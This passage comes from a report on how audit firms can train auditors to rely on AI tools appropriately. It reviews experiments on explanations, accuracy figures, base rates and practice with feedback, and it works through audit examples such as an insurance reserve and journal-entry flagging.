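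The case does not test how auditors respond to wrong AI advice. It contains two forecasts of mobility but does not reveal which was closer to the truth, so a larger correction shows more reliance on the specialist but not necessarily a better decision. The memo explained a single estimate, and the managers received no training beforehand. The experiment therefore supports fuller explanations as a possible remedy for algorithm aversion, but it can't show whether training in a tool's decision logic would help auditors reject a bad estimate.

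### What an auditor could ask about the reserve

The same case shows how a lesson could make auditors more critical. Management and the specialist differ by six percentage points on mobility and by $28 million on the reserve. If mobility explains the whole gap and the relationship is linear, each point changes the reserve by about $4.7 million ($28 million ÷ 6).

| Expected mobility | Reserve, if the relationship is linear |
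|---|---|
| 16% below normal (management) | $560 million |
| 13% below normal | $574 million |
| 10% below normal (specialist) | $588 million |
| 5% below normal | $611 million |

An auditor who knows this can ask for the tool's result with management's mobility forecast of 16%. If the tool then gives $560 million, the whole gap comes from the mobility forecast. If it gives $570 million, $10 million of the gap comes from something else, such as different claims data or a different assumption about how fast claims settle. Running the tool at 13% would test whether the relationship is linear. A result far from $574 million would mean the auditor can't use $4.7 million a point for quick estimates.

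The auditor can also work out how accurate the forecast needs to be. If a difference becomes material at $14 million, the specialist's forecast of 10% below normal would have to be wrong by three points, with the correct figure at 13%, before the difference fell to that level. The auditor can then ask whether the evidence supports 10% more strongly than 13%, which is a more manageable question than whether the reserve is "reasonable".

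The five reasons in the detailed memo all suggest that travel would recover from its low point in April 2020, but none shows why it would reach 90% of normal rather than 87%. More air passengers do not necessarily mean more car accidents. The memo also compares park visits in July with a period in January and February, so some of the increase probably reflects the season. An auditor who knew that mobility drove the estimate would have a reason to examine these figures closely.

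Someone with insurance experience might object, more basically, that the auditor should ask why a forecast of future mobility affects the reserve at all. A claims reserve normally covers accidents that have already happened, and next year's traffic can't change their number. The case may simplify the accounting to make the task manageable, but a real model could contain the same error. To notice it, an auditor has to know which inputs the tool uses and what the reserve is for.

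### When people learn how an AI system works

Explanations of AI are older than language models. Expert systems, which became popular in the 1970s and 1980s, applied rules that programmers had written from specialists' knowledge. According to Mueller and colleagues, many early explainable systems were designed to describe their internal goals and strategies in words. An expert system could often list the actual rules behind its conclusion, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

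In 1995, Ye and Johnson tested such explanations by asking 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for audit tasks. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and the most effective kind justified each step instead of only listing the rules the system had followed. This is early evidence that good reasons make advice more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether they make reliance more appropriate.

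A more recent study, *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025), tested an explanation of a whole model. It asked German-speaking online workers to forecast sales for a fictional toy company. A product manager forecast 70,000 units, while a data scientist using an algorithm forecast 50,000. Some participants read how the algorithm worked, including how it classified social media posts and news articles as positive or negative. They also read how developers train an algorithm on one set of data and check it on another.

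In the first experiment, this information made almost no difference. Participants who received it reported giving the algorithm's forecast 57% of the weight in their decision, compared with 56% for the others. Pinzger's analysis covered 196 people and excluded 104 who answered an attention question wrongly. That question was arguably confusing because all three options were correct, but the result was much the same with everyone included.

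The second experiment had 90 participants and compared three amounts of information. The average weight on the algorithm was 47% with almost no information, 60% with a short explanation of how it worked, and 59% with a longer explanation that added examples and summaries. Both explanations increased the weight by a statistically significant amount, but the longer one did not increase it further.

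The two experiments may be compatible. Even the less informed participants in the first experiment knew that the algorithm combined data from several sources, whereas the least informed group in the second knew only that the data scientist had developed an algorithm. A few basic facts may therefore account for most of the effect, although Pinzger did not test this directly.

For an audit firm, the result suggests that a short account could be enough to reduce algorithm aversion, but not that it would help auditors recognise a bad forecast. The sales task had no right answer, and much of the information was too general to reveal one. Knowing that developers checked an algorithm on separate data may be reassuring, but it does not help anyone decide between 50,000 and 70,000 toys. The $4.7 million figure in the reserve case is more useful because the auditor can apply it to the disputed estimate.

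### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance as the mazes became harder, but when the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to understand, and people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

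Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the likely benefit. This would explain many of the disappointing results in earlier experiments, where reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In an audit, an explanation that gives the page and wording of a clause can save the auditor from searching a 60-page contract. But three paragraphs of reasoning about a reserve may take as long to verify as making a fresh estimate, so a busy auditor may accept them unchecked.

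Mazes are a favourable test because anyone can trace a route and see whether it reaches the exit. Most audit estimates cannot be checked so quickly. The maze studies also focused on over-reliance, so they provide little evidence about whether people rejected correct answers.

The accuracy of the explanation also matters. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on medical images, found that explanations helped when their accuracy matched that of the advice. People performed worse when correct advice came with an inaccurate explanation, and accurate explanations misled them into agreeing with wrong advice.

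An audit tool could easily give an accurate explanation alongside a wrong conclusion. Suppose a lease contract runs for five years and the customer is almost certain to extend it by three. The tool quotes the five-year clause correctly and concludes that the lease term is five years, but the term for accounting purposes should probably be eight. An auditor who finds the quotation in the contract may think the check is complete. A lesson should teach auditors to check both that the quotation is accurate and that it supports the conclusion.

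Other experiments found that explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) describes a test with 200 participants. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, people who saw which features had influenced the AI switched more often from their own wrong answer to the AI's right one, but were not clearly better at keeping their own right answer when the AI was wrong. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) also found that this type of explanation did not enable people to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

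In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues showed some participants the features that had influenced the AI, others similar examples, and others both. None of these explanations improved reliance compared with showing the advice alone. The explanations with examples seemed to make the AI easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice.

Matschak and colleagues studied how people's sense of understanding a model relates to their reliance on it. In March 2025, they asked 200 online workers whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants first answered without help, then saw advice from a machine learning model and could change their answer. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was wrong half the time. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw how each feature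 of the car had influenced the advice.

The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were more likely to switch to its answers, and this link was about equally strong for right and wrong answers. They also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and each of these beliefs was associated with accepting more wrong advice. But among people with similar beliefs about its competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice.

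This does not prove that the explanations increased over-reliance. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI. The explanations had a correlation of 0.04 with switching to right answers and 0.11 with switching to wrong ones, both small enough to be due to chance. A firm should still be wary of judging a course by whether trainees agree with statements such as "I understand how this tool works", because in this experiment people who agreed with them also followed more wrong advice.

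### Showing the evidence as well as the reasons

If people mainly need an easier way to check an AI's answers, showing them the underlying documents may work better than giving them the AI's reasons. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use both. The 208 online participants each considered eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized open language model, judged whether each claim was true, and half of its verdicts were wrong.

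Participants either used the verdict or chose to do more research. One group's explanation only restated the verdict and the AI's level of certainty. Another group received reasons for the verdict, and a third received reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the AI's uncertainty |
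|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination, d′, calculated from these averages | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations made no clear difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and discrimination was almost the same in all three groups. People who received written reasons rated them helpful but opened less of the evidence. Some probably treated the explanation as a summary and relied on it instead of reading more of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, but it could in an audit if the explanation left out an important clause.

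The experiment can't show whether evidence helped, because every group had it. Participants named evidence most often as a basis for their decisions, and many of those not given written reasons said they used it to judge the claims. It may have helped all three groups equally, which would explain why adding reasons changed so little. To find out, researchers would need another group without access to the documents.

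Where a tool shows its evidence may affect whether people check it. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, 64% opened both documents for every claim. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed, but it suggests that an audit tool should display the relevant page next to its conclusion, so that auditors don't have to leave the tool and search a client's files.

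Evidence can mislead too. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign of credibility. Auditors usually know where a document came from, and the lesson should remind them to consider that. A bank statement obtained directly from the bank is normally stronger evidence than a spreadsheet from management, even if the spreadsheet contains more numbers.

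A course could teach auditors to open the source before reading the tool's reasons, so that the reasons don't determine what they look for. Nobody in this experiment learned to do this, so the idea is untested.

### The missing trial

A limited web search in December 2026 found no trial that randomly assigned auditors to learn how a particular tool reaches its conclusions and then scored how they handled its correct and incorrect advice.

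A firm could turn the reserve case into such a trial. In one version, the AI system's forecast is sound because the latest travel data show mobility at 10% below normal, and the full $28 million correction is right. In the other, the system has used an outdated file, and the latest data show mobility at 15% below normal. That is only one point from management's forecast, so the right correction is about $4.7 million.

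All the auditors would have the same memo and access to the same data. Half would first learn how the system uses the mobility forecast and how to run it with a different forecast. The others would spend the same time on a general lesson about AI. The lesson about the system would have worked if the auditors who took it came closer than the others to $28 million in the sound version and to $4.7 million in the faulty one.

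The trial should also include an error the lesson did not mention, such as a year of claim payments missing from the data. Auditors who have just learned that mobility drives the estimate may check the travel figures carefully and overlook everything else.

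## Teaching how often a tool is wrong and on which cases

An auditor can understand how a tool works without knowing how often it fails. A lesson on the tool's past errors can teach this, but a single accuracy figure mostly affects how much of the tool's output people accept overall. Separate figures for different types of case are more useful because they show auditors where to look for mistakes.

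### One accuracy figure for 100,000 journal entries

Suppose a company posts 100,000 journal entries in a year, and 0.1% of them (100 entries) contain a misstatement. A tool flags 90% of the misstated entries and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

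The tool classifies 97,992 entries correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. Only 90 of its 2,088 flags, or about 4%, point to real misstatements, but an auditor might take the advertised figure to mean that 98% of them do. Correct entries outnumber misstated ones by 999 to one, so even a 2% error rate on them produces far more flags than the misstatements do.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to which tool is better. A tool that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. If the firm made its tool more selective, so that it caught only 70% of misstated entries but wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the rest, accuracy would rise to 99.5% and the number of flags would fall to about 570. But the tool would miss 30 misstatements instead of ten.

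The share of flags that are real depends on the client as well as the tool. This table keeps the original tool and changes only the proportion of misstated entries, known as the base rate:

| Misstated entries | Flags | Real flags | Share of flags that are real | Misstatements missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,009 | 9 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,088 | 90 | 4% | 10 |
| 1% | 2,880 | 900 | 31% | 100 |
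| 50% | 46,000 | 45,000 | 98% | 5,000 |

A test set might resemble the last row, though no real client would. If a developer tested the tool on equal numbers of misstated and correct entries, 98% of its flags would be real misstatements. An auditor who expected the same rate from a client's books would greatly overestimate how many of the flags were real.

People often give the base rate too little weight, a mistake called base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, about 7% of women who test positive have the disease. Even doctors often give the 80% detection rate as the answer. An auditor makes the same mistake by reading "catches 90% of misstatements" as "90% of flags are misstatements".

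One proposed remedy is to use counts instead of percentages, as in the first table. Instructors could ask auditors to fill in that table for one of their own clients, using a low and a high guess for the number of misstated entries.

### What to do with flagged and unflagged entries

Teaching only the 4% figure could do harm, because auditors who expect false alarms may treat flags less sceptically, as they did in Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' experiment. The course should therefore also teach that a flagged entry has a 1 in 23 chance of being misstated, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an entry picked at random.

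Checking 2,088 flags at ten minutes each would take about 350 hours, so auditors will look for ways to save time. They can start with the largest entries and the highest risk scores. They can also group flags that share an innocent cause, such as a payroll system that posts at midnight, but they should confirm the cause and test some entries from the group.

An unflagged entry has only about a 1 in 9,800 chance of being misstated, but the ten misstated entries that the tool missed may still add up to a material amount. If an auditor tests a random sample of 100 unflagged entries, the chance of including even one of the ten is about 1%, so finding no misstatements provides almost no reassurance. A better approach is to test entries of the kind the tool tends to miss, or to select entries by a method that doesn't depend on the tool's score.

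### What a record of errors should contain

Auditors need separate figures for missed problems and false alarms, broken down by type of client and transaction. Each figure should come with the number of cases it is based on and the version of the tool. For example, if a tool was right on 18 of 20 injury claims, its true accuracy on such claims could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

Auditors can easily count a tool's false alarms because they investigate the entries it flags, but they open few unflagged entries, so misses are much harder to count. A firm that records only the errors it happens to find will probably conclude that its tool misses almost nothing. To estimate the miss rate, the firm can plant known misstatements in old data and see how many the tool catches, although this tests only the kinds the firm thought to plant. Thorough checks of completed audits may reveal other kinds.

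The firm should also ask where the supplier's figures came from. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) criticises earlier experiments for splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets. This is the best case for an AI system because the test cases closely resemble those it learned from. A test on data from a later year, or from clients whose data the developer never used, is closer to how auditors will use the tool.

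Two tools with the same accuracy can affect people very differently, as an experiment by von Felten and colleagues illustrates. They asked 46 online participants in the UK, mostly without medical expertise, to diagnose patients from their symptoms with a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical disease that the instructions described as very rare in Europe. Participants judged 60 cases with each of two AI tools, answering first alone and then with the tool's advice. The researchers built one tool from equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mainly from dengue cases, so the second diagnosed dengue too often. They selected the cases participants saw so that each tool was right half the time.

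| | Balanced tool | Tool that favoured dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 58% | 75% |

Participants became much less willing to follow the tool that favoured dengue, even when it was right. But over time they became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice, so they seem to have picked up some of its bias while rejecting much of its useful advice. Telling them that each tool was 50% accurate would not have shown them how the tools differed. Similarly, if an audit tool flags nearly every weekend entry, auditors may start dismissing all weekend flags, including the correct ones.

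### How people respond to an accuracy figure

Most experiments on error information state an accuracy figure before or during the task instead of training anyone.

Watson's doctoral dissertation, *Through the Looking Glass* (2024), comes closest to the question an audit firm faces. It studied whether describing an AI tool's past reliability or explaining its process reduces auditors' algorithm aversion when the tool helps with a complex estimate. Participants were more inclined to rely on the tool when they knew its past reliability. Explaining its process did not significantly increase reliance, which Watson attributes to low statistical power.

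Watson concludes that firms can increase reliance mainly by providing reliability information. The evidence that this works better than providing process information is weaker than the conclusion suggests. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other do not prove that the first works better, especially if the experiment was too small. Further analysis suggested that an explanation might increase reliance indirectly, by raising people's confidence in the AI and their opinion of its evidence. The aim was to increase reliance, which helps only if the tool's output is good enough to rely on.

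A high accuracy figure doesn't always increase reliance either. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 US online workers to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others were reporting its value on a business loan application. They then received advice from an estate agent or an algorithm. Half learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate to within $5,000.

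| Adviser and purpose | Weight of advice without the figure | With the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting to a lender | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, reporting to a lender | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The figure increased reliance on the algorithm when people were deciding whether to sell, but not when they were reporting to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify a number pay more attention to the 10% error rate, and that they forgive a person's errors more easily than an algorithm's. Auditors also have to justify their numbers, so they may react like the people reporting to a lender. But that group already gave the algorithm a lot of weight, which left less room for an increase. The researchers set every piece of advice 6% below the participant's own first estimate, so the results can't show whether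 people relied on it appropriately.

In a pilot, the researchers compared stated accuracy rates of 90% and 99% and found no clear difference in reliance. If this holds more widely, people may hear both figures as "high", although a tool that is 99% accurate makes a tenth as many errors as one that is 90% accurate.

Telling auditors about errors could also worsen algorithm aversion. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Commerford and others in which auditors learned second-hand about a specialist's mistakes. The auditors then discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from human specialists. A lesson on a tool's errors should therefore include the error rate of the people or methods the tool replaces, if the firm knows that rate.

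*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a lower accuracy figure with 281 online participants, who decided whether to approve loans with advice from an AI system. Telling them that the system was 75% accurate had no clear effect on how much they relied on it. Comparing that accuracy with something familiar, such as a five-day weather forecast, also had no clear effect on reliance, and people who saw a comparison made fewer correct decisions.

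On average, participants decided 52% of cases correctly, but they would have scored 70% by accepting all the advice. He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own ability. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that people gave AI predictions too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they doubted the AI. To decide whose answer to prefer, an auditor needs to know their own accuracy as well as the tool's.

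The wording of an error rate can also affect how often people follow a tool's wrong advice. In an experiment with 175 people classifying images of tissue, Vicente and Matute told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The first group followed less of the AI's wrong advice. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether such wording matters, so a firm could give auditors both numbers.

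### Judging a tool without feedback

Auditors often wait years to learn whether an estimate was right. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people judge a model before they learn whether it was right. With advice from a model, online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again.

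In the first experiment, 301 participants received no information about the model's accuracy. The researchers used three models that were each correct on 70% of the first 20 cases but differed in how often they agreed with answers that most people gave confidently. Participants whose model had agreed with those answers more often followed it more on later cases, whether its advice was right or wrong.

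In the second experiment, the researchers told 466 new participants, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People who were told 80% relied on the model more, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. But the pattern of reliance was again similar whether the model's advice was right or wrong. The figure helped people judge the model as a whole, but not decide which of its answers to reject.

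If an auditor shares management's optimism about a reserve, a model with the same bias would seem reliable because it kept agreeing with the auditor, while a better model would seem faulty. Showing the auditor how accurate each model was on past reserves would correct that impression.

### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared an overall accuracy figure with more specific ones. The researchers asked 272 US online workers to judge whether 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of the cases. One group saw the AI's confidence score, which is its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. Another saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a second, simpler model to find where the first one made mistakes.

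| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Advice and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice, so the specific figures seem to have helped them reject some of the wrong advice.

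The same figures could also mislead people, however. The AI made eight mistakes. In four, the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were below 80%, and people who saw either figure followed the wrong advice less often than those who saw only the advice. In the other four, the figures were high, and people who saw either one followed the wrong advice more often. An auditor who learns that a tool is 95% accurate on standard leases may likewise check those leases less carefully and miss more of the remaining errors.

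All participants learned the right answer after every decision, so the gains might be smaller without that feedback. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the comparison with it was not randomised.

### Cases unlike the training data

A tool's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform on a case unlike anything in its training data, and people may not adjust for this. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on the AI more for unfamiliar data, even though it performed worse there. This may be because unfamiliar cases are also harder for people, who then look for help.

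Warnings about individual cases can help people correct an AI's predictions. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked online participants to adjust an AI's predictions. Participants should have made larger corrections when a case was unlike the training data, but their corrections to familiar and unfamiliar cases were too similar. Warning participants when a case had unusual values brought their answers an average of 35% closer to the best possible prediction. Also telling them when a case was familiar increased the improvement to 49%.

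Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, also found that a score based on how far a case was from the training data helped people disregard unreliable results from health tools. Both experiments changed what people saw on screen, so neither shows that auditors could learn to recognise unfamiliar cases themselves. Puppart and Aru describe something closer to training, a short warning about unfamiliar data that reduced over-reliance.

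To teach this skill, the firm has to tell auditors what the training data contained. If a contract tool learned from English-language leases of up to 15 years, a 40-year lease or one translated from Portuguese should prompt a manual review. Unusual combinations are harder to notice. Short leases and large refund terms may each be common in the training data but never appear in the same contract, and a list of normal ranges would not show that. Software can check combinations more easily than a person can, so the firm should build a warning into the tool if possible and use the course to explain what to do when it appears.

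### Error rates or knowledge of the process

Watson's result might suggest that auditors need a tool's error rates more than they need to know how it works, and a strong record may be the more direct way to reassure auditors who distrust a good tool. However, an overall error rate gives auditors the same reason to accept every output. It can change how willing they are to accept outputs in general, but it can't by itself help them tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

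Knowing a tool's error rate for each type of case can help an auditor decide which outputs to check. Suppose a tool estimates the cost of 800 motor claims and 200 injury claims, and is wrong on 20 of the motor claims and 80 of the injury claims. Its overall accuracy is 90%. An auditor who knows only that figure and has time to check 200 estimates would choose them at random and find about 20 of the 100 errors. An auditor who knows the separate rates would check the injury claims and could find 80.

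Even then, 120 of the 200 injury estimates are right, and the error rate doesn't show which ones. An auditor who knows that the tool uses compensation levels from before a change in the law can start with the claims that fall under the new law. Error rates identify the group of claims to check, but the auditor needs to know how the tool works to find the likely errors within it.

Knowing how a tool reaches its answers is also the only guide when something happens for the first time. Even low past error rates for a reserve model don't show an auditor the effect of a court closure if the courts were open in every year the firm tested.

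## Practising on worked cases with feedback

An auditor who knows that a tool is less reliable for claims under a new law may still accept its estimate for such a claim when busy. Practice lets auditors apply what they know to real outputs and learn straight away whether they judged them correctly. Experiments, none of them on auditors, have found that such practice can teach people the task itself and change how much they rely on AI, but have rarely shown that it makes people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

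### One case, step by step

Suppose a tool estimates the final cost of individual insurance claims. A practice case could run like this:

1. The trainee reads the file of an injury claim and writes down an estimate of £60,000, with a short reason.
2. The trainee sees the tool's estimate of £38,000.
3. The trainee settles on a final figure and notes what they checked.
4. The trainer reveals that the insurer eventually paid £63,000. The tool had used compensation levels from before a change in the law, and the accident date in the file would have shown this.
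5. The trainee compares the claim with two similar ones, from just before and just after the change, and writes a rule for when to check the tool.

The last step adapts a method from *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021). Without the contrasting claims, a trainee might write an overly broad rule, such as "ignore the tool on injuries".

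Feedback seems essential. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, the first with 123 undergraduates. Participants answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed five of them with a large language model prompted to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a record of good advice 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

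However, the feedback mainly taught people how far to believe an adviser in general. In the first experiment, when a model that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer, it was about as persuasive as it was overall. Auditors need to learn when to reject an answer from a tool that is usually right, which is harder to learn.

### Learning which cases to leave to the AI

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried to teach this with 150 US online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers built a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 worked through nine teaching cases and wrote a rule after each. They then took a 15-question test without feedback, with their rules still on screen. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI without seeing its answer. Another group of 50 had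 no teaching but could see the AI's answers.

Both groups scored about 58% overall for how closely their answers matched the right ones. The taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves (68% against 58%) but worse on those they left to the AI (51% against 58%). Because the untaught group could see the AI's answers, the comparison probably understates what the teaching achieved.

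Only 25 of the 50 taught participants worked out the right rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, for instance that the AI was good at questions about "people" when it was good at questions about musicians. Participants with the right rules scored 62.8%, compared with 53.5% for the rest, although the higher-scoring group may simply have been more attentive. Even that group often failed to follow its own rules. A trainer should therefore read the rules trainees write and correct them before the trainees move on.

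The researchers used a simulated AI because they had found only a few small groups of questions on which a leading real model failed. An audit firm may have the same problem, so before it builds a course around a tool's weak spots, it should check that the tool's errors fall into groups an auditor could recognise.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for such groups. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people lose the most accuracy by using the AI when they shouldn't or ignoring it when they should use it. A language model then describes each group, and people learn the resulting rules through practice. The training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in unclear images with an AI's help. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions, and showing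 people recommendations about when to use the AI, without the practice, made them do worse on those questions. Participants also saw figures on human and AI accuracy, so the benefit may depend partly on combining these with practice.

A firm that chooses its cases by hand can still use the algorithm's goal. The best cases for practice are those in which auditors misjudge the tool, whether the tool is right or wrong. Auditors who reject every injury estimate, for example, need practice on ones that are right.

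### Eight exercises in finding the AI's mistakes

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether an exercise in looking for an AI's mistakes makes people rely on it more appropriately. The 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. They received advice from BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained for this task. A separate technique highlighted the ten words that seemed to have influenced each of BERT's verdicts most. Participants judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it, and BERT was right about eight in each set.

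In the exercise, participants "debugged" the AI's work on eight more reviews. They decided whether each verdict was right and corrected any highlights they thought were misleading. They then learned whether the verdict was right and which corrections they had missed. The AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews, and the highlights were informative for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones.

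The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three orders or to a control group. Fifty-nine people saw the reviews in random order, 60 saw the AI's best work first (starting with correct verdicts and informative highlights), and 58 saw its worst work first. The 57 in the control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

| Before → after the exercise | All three orders | Worst work first | Other two orders combined |
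|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% | 67% → 63% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 68% → 66% | 71% → 66% | 67% → 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% | 32% → 28% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% | 36% → 30% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% | 66% → 61% |

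He and colleagues report reliance separately only for the group that saw the worst work first, so the last column is an estimate calculated from the other two.

After the exercise, people were less willing to switch to the AI's right answers and no better at resisting its wrong ones. When they and the AI initially disagreed, their average d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 0.05 before the exercise and −0.25 after it. These estimates are rough because the AI was wrong on only two of the ten reviews in each set, but they show no improvement.

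The researchers attribute this to a bad first impression of the AI among people who saw its weaknesses early. Some of the figures fit this explanation. RAIR fell by 14 percentage points in the group that saw the worst work first, compared with about six in the other two. That group's average estimate of how many of the AI's ten verdicts were right fell from 6.0 to 5.6. The estimate rose from 5.9 to 6.1 in the group that saw the best work first and hardly changed in the random-order group (6.1 to 6.0). After the exercise, 14 people in the best-first group were right on at least 80% of the reviews without agreeing with the AI every time. The other two debugging groups had nine such people each, and the control group had 11.

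This is weak support because reliance did not differ significantly between the three orders, or between the debugging groups and the control group. The fall in reliance comes only from a before-and-after comparison, and tiredness may explain part of it. The whole session took 51 minutes on average, and participants found the exercise mentally demanding.

### How many errors to include, and in what order

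The share of cases the AI got wrong may have been a bigger problem than the order of the cases. The AI was wrong on 20% of the reviews in the main task but 50% of those in the exercise. Participants already underestimated the AI, and anyone who took the exercise as a fair sample of its performance would have had good reason to rely on the AI less.

A practice set needs more errors than real work contains, because a realistic rate would leave too few to teach several weaknesses. The trainer should therefore tell auditors that the set contains extra errors and give them the real rate. In a trial, the control group should also receive the real rate.

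Starting with a run of failures seems unwise, but a long run of successes could lead trainees to rely on the tool too much. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on the language model from the start and became warier only when they saw it make mistakes. Mixing right and wrong outputs throughout avoids both problems. Pairing a case the tool got right with a similar one it got wrong also helps trainees see the difference between them. Nobody has shown that this order works best, so a large firm could randomly assign classes to different orders and compare the results.

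### Showing trainees their own mistakes

People can rely on a tool too little because they overrate themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct this. The 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, first alone and then with AI advice that was right two thirds of the time. About half the participants took a four-question tutorial between two sets of six questions. It showed them the right answer to each question and explained why any other answer they had chosen was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions.

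Among people who had misjudged their score on the first set, the tutorial reduced the average gap between estimated and actual scores from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their reliance changed in opposite directions, depending on whether they had overrated or underrated themselves:

| Before → after the tutorial | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
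| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

Gaole He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overrated themselves and harmed those who had underrated themselves. The harm was statistically significant, but the benefit missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They suggest that those who had underrated themselves became overconfident, or lost faith in the AI after seeing its mistakes.

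Luck could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone who usually gets four of six questions right expects four but happens to get five. The researchers would class this person as underrating themselves. On the next six questions, the person will probably get about four right, with or without a tutorial. Someone who had bad luck at first will likewise probably improve. To rule out this effect, called regression to the mean, the researchers would have to compare people who underrated themselves and took the tutorial with similar people who did not take it. Across all participants, those who took the tutorial did not differ significantly on the second set from those who didn't.

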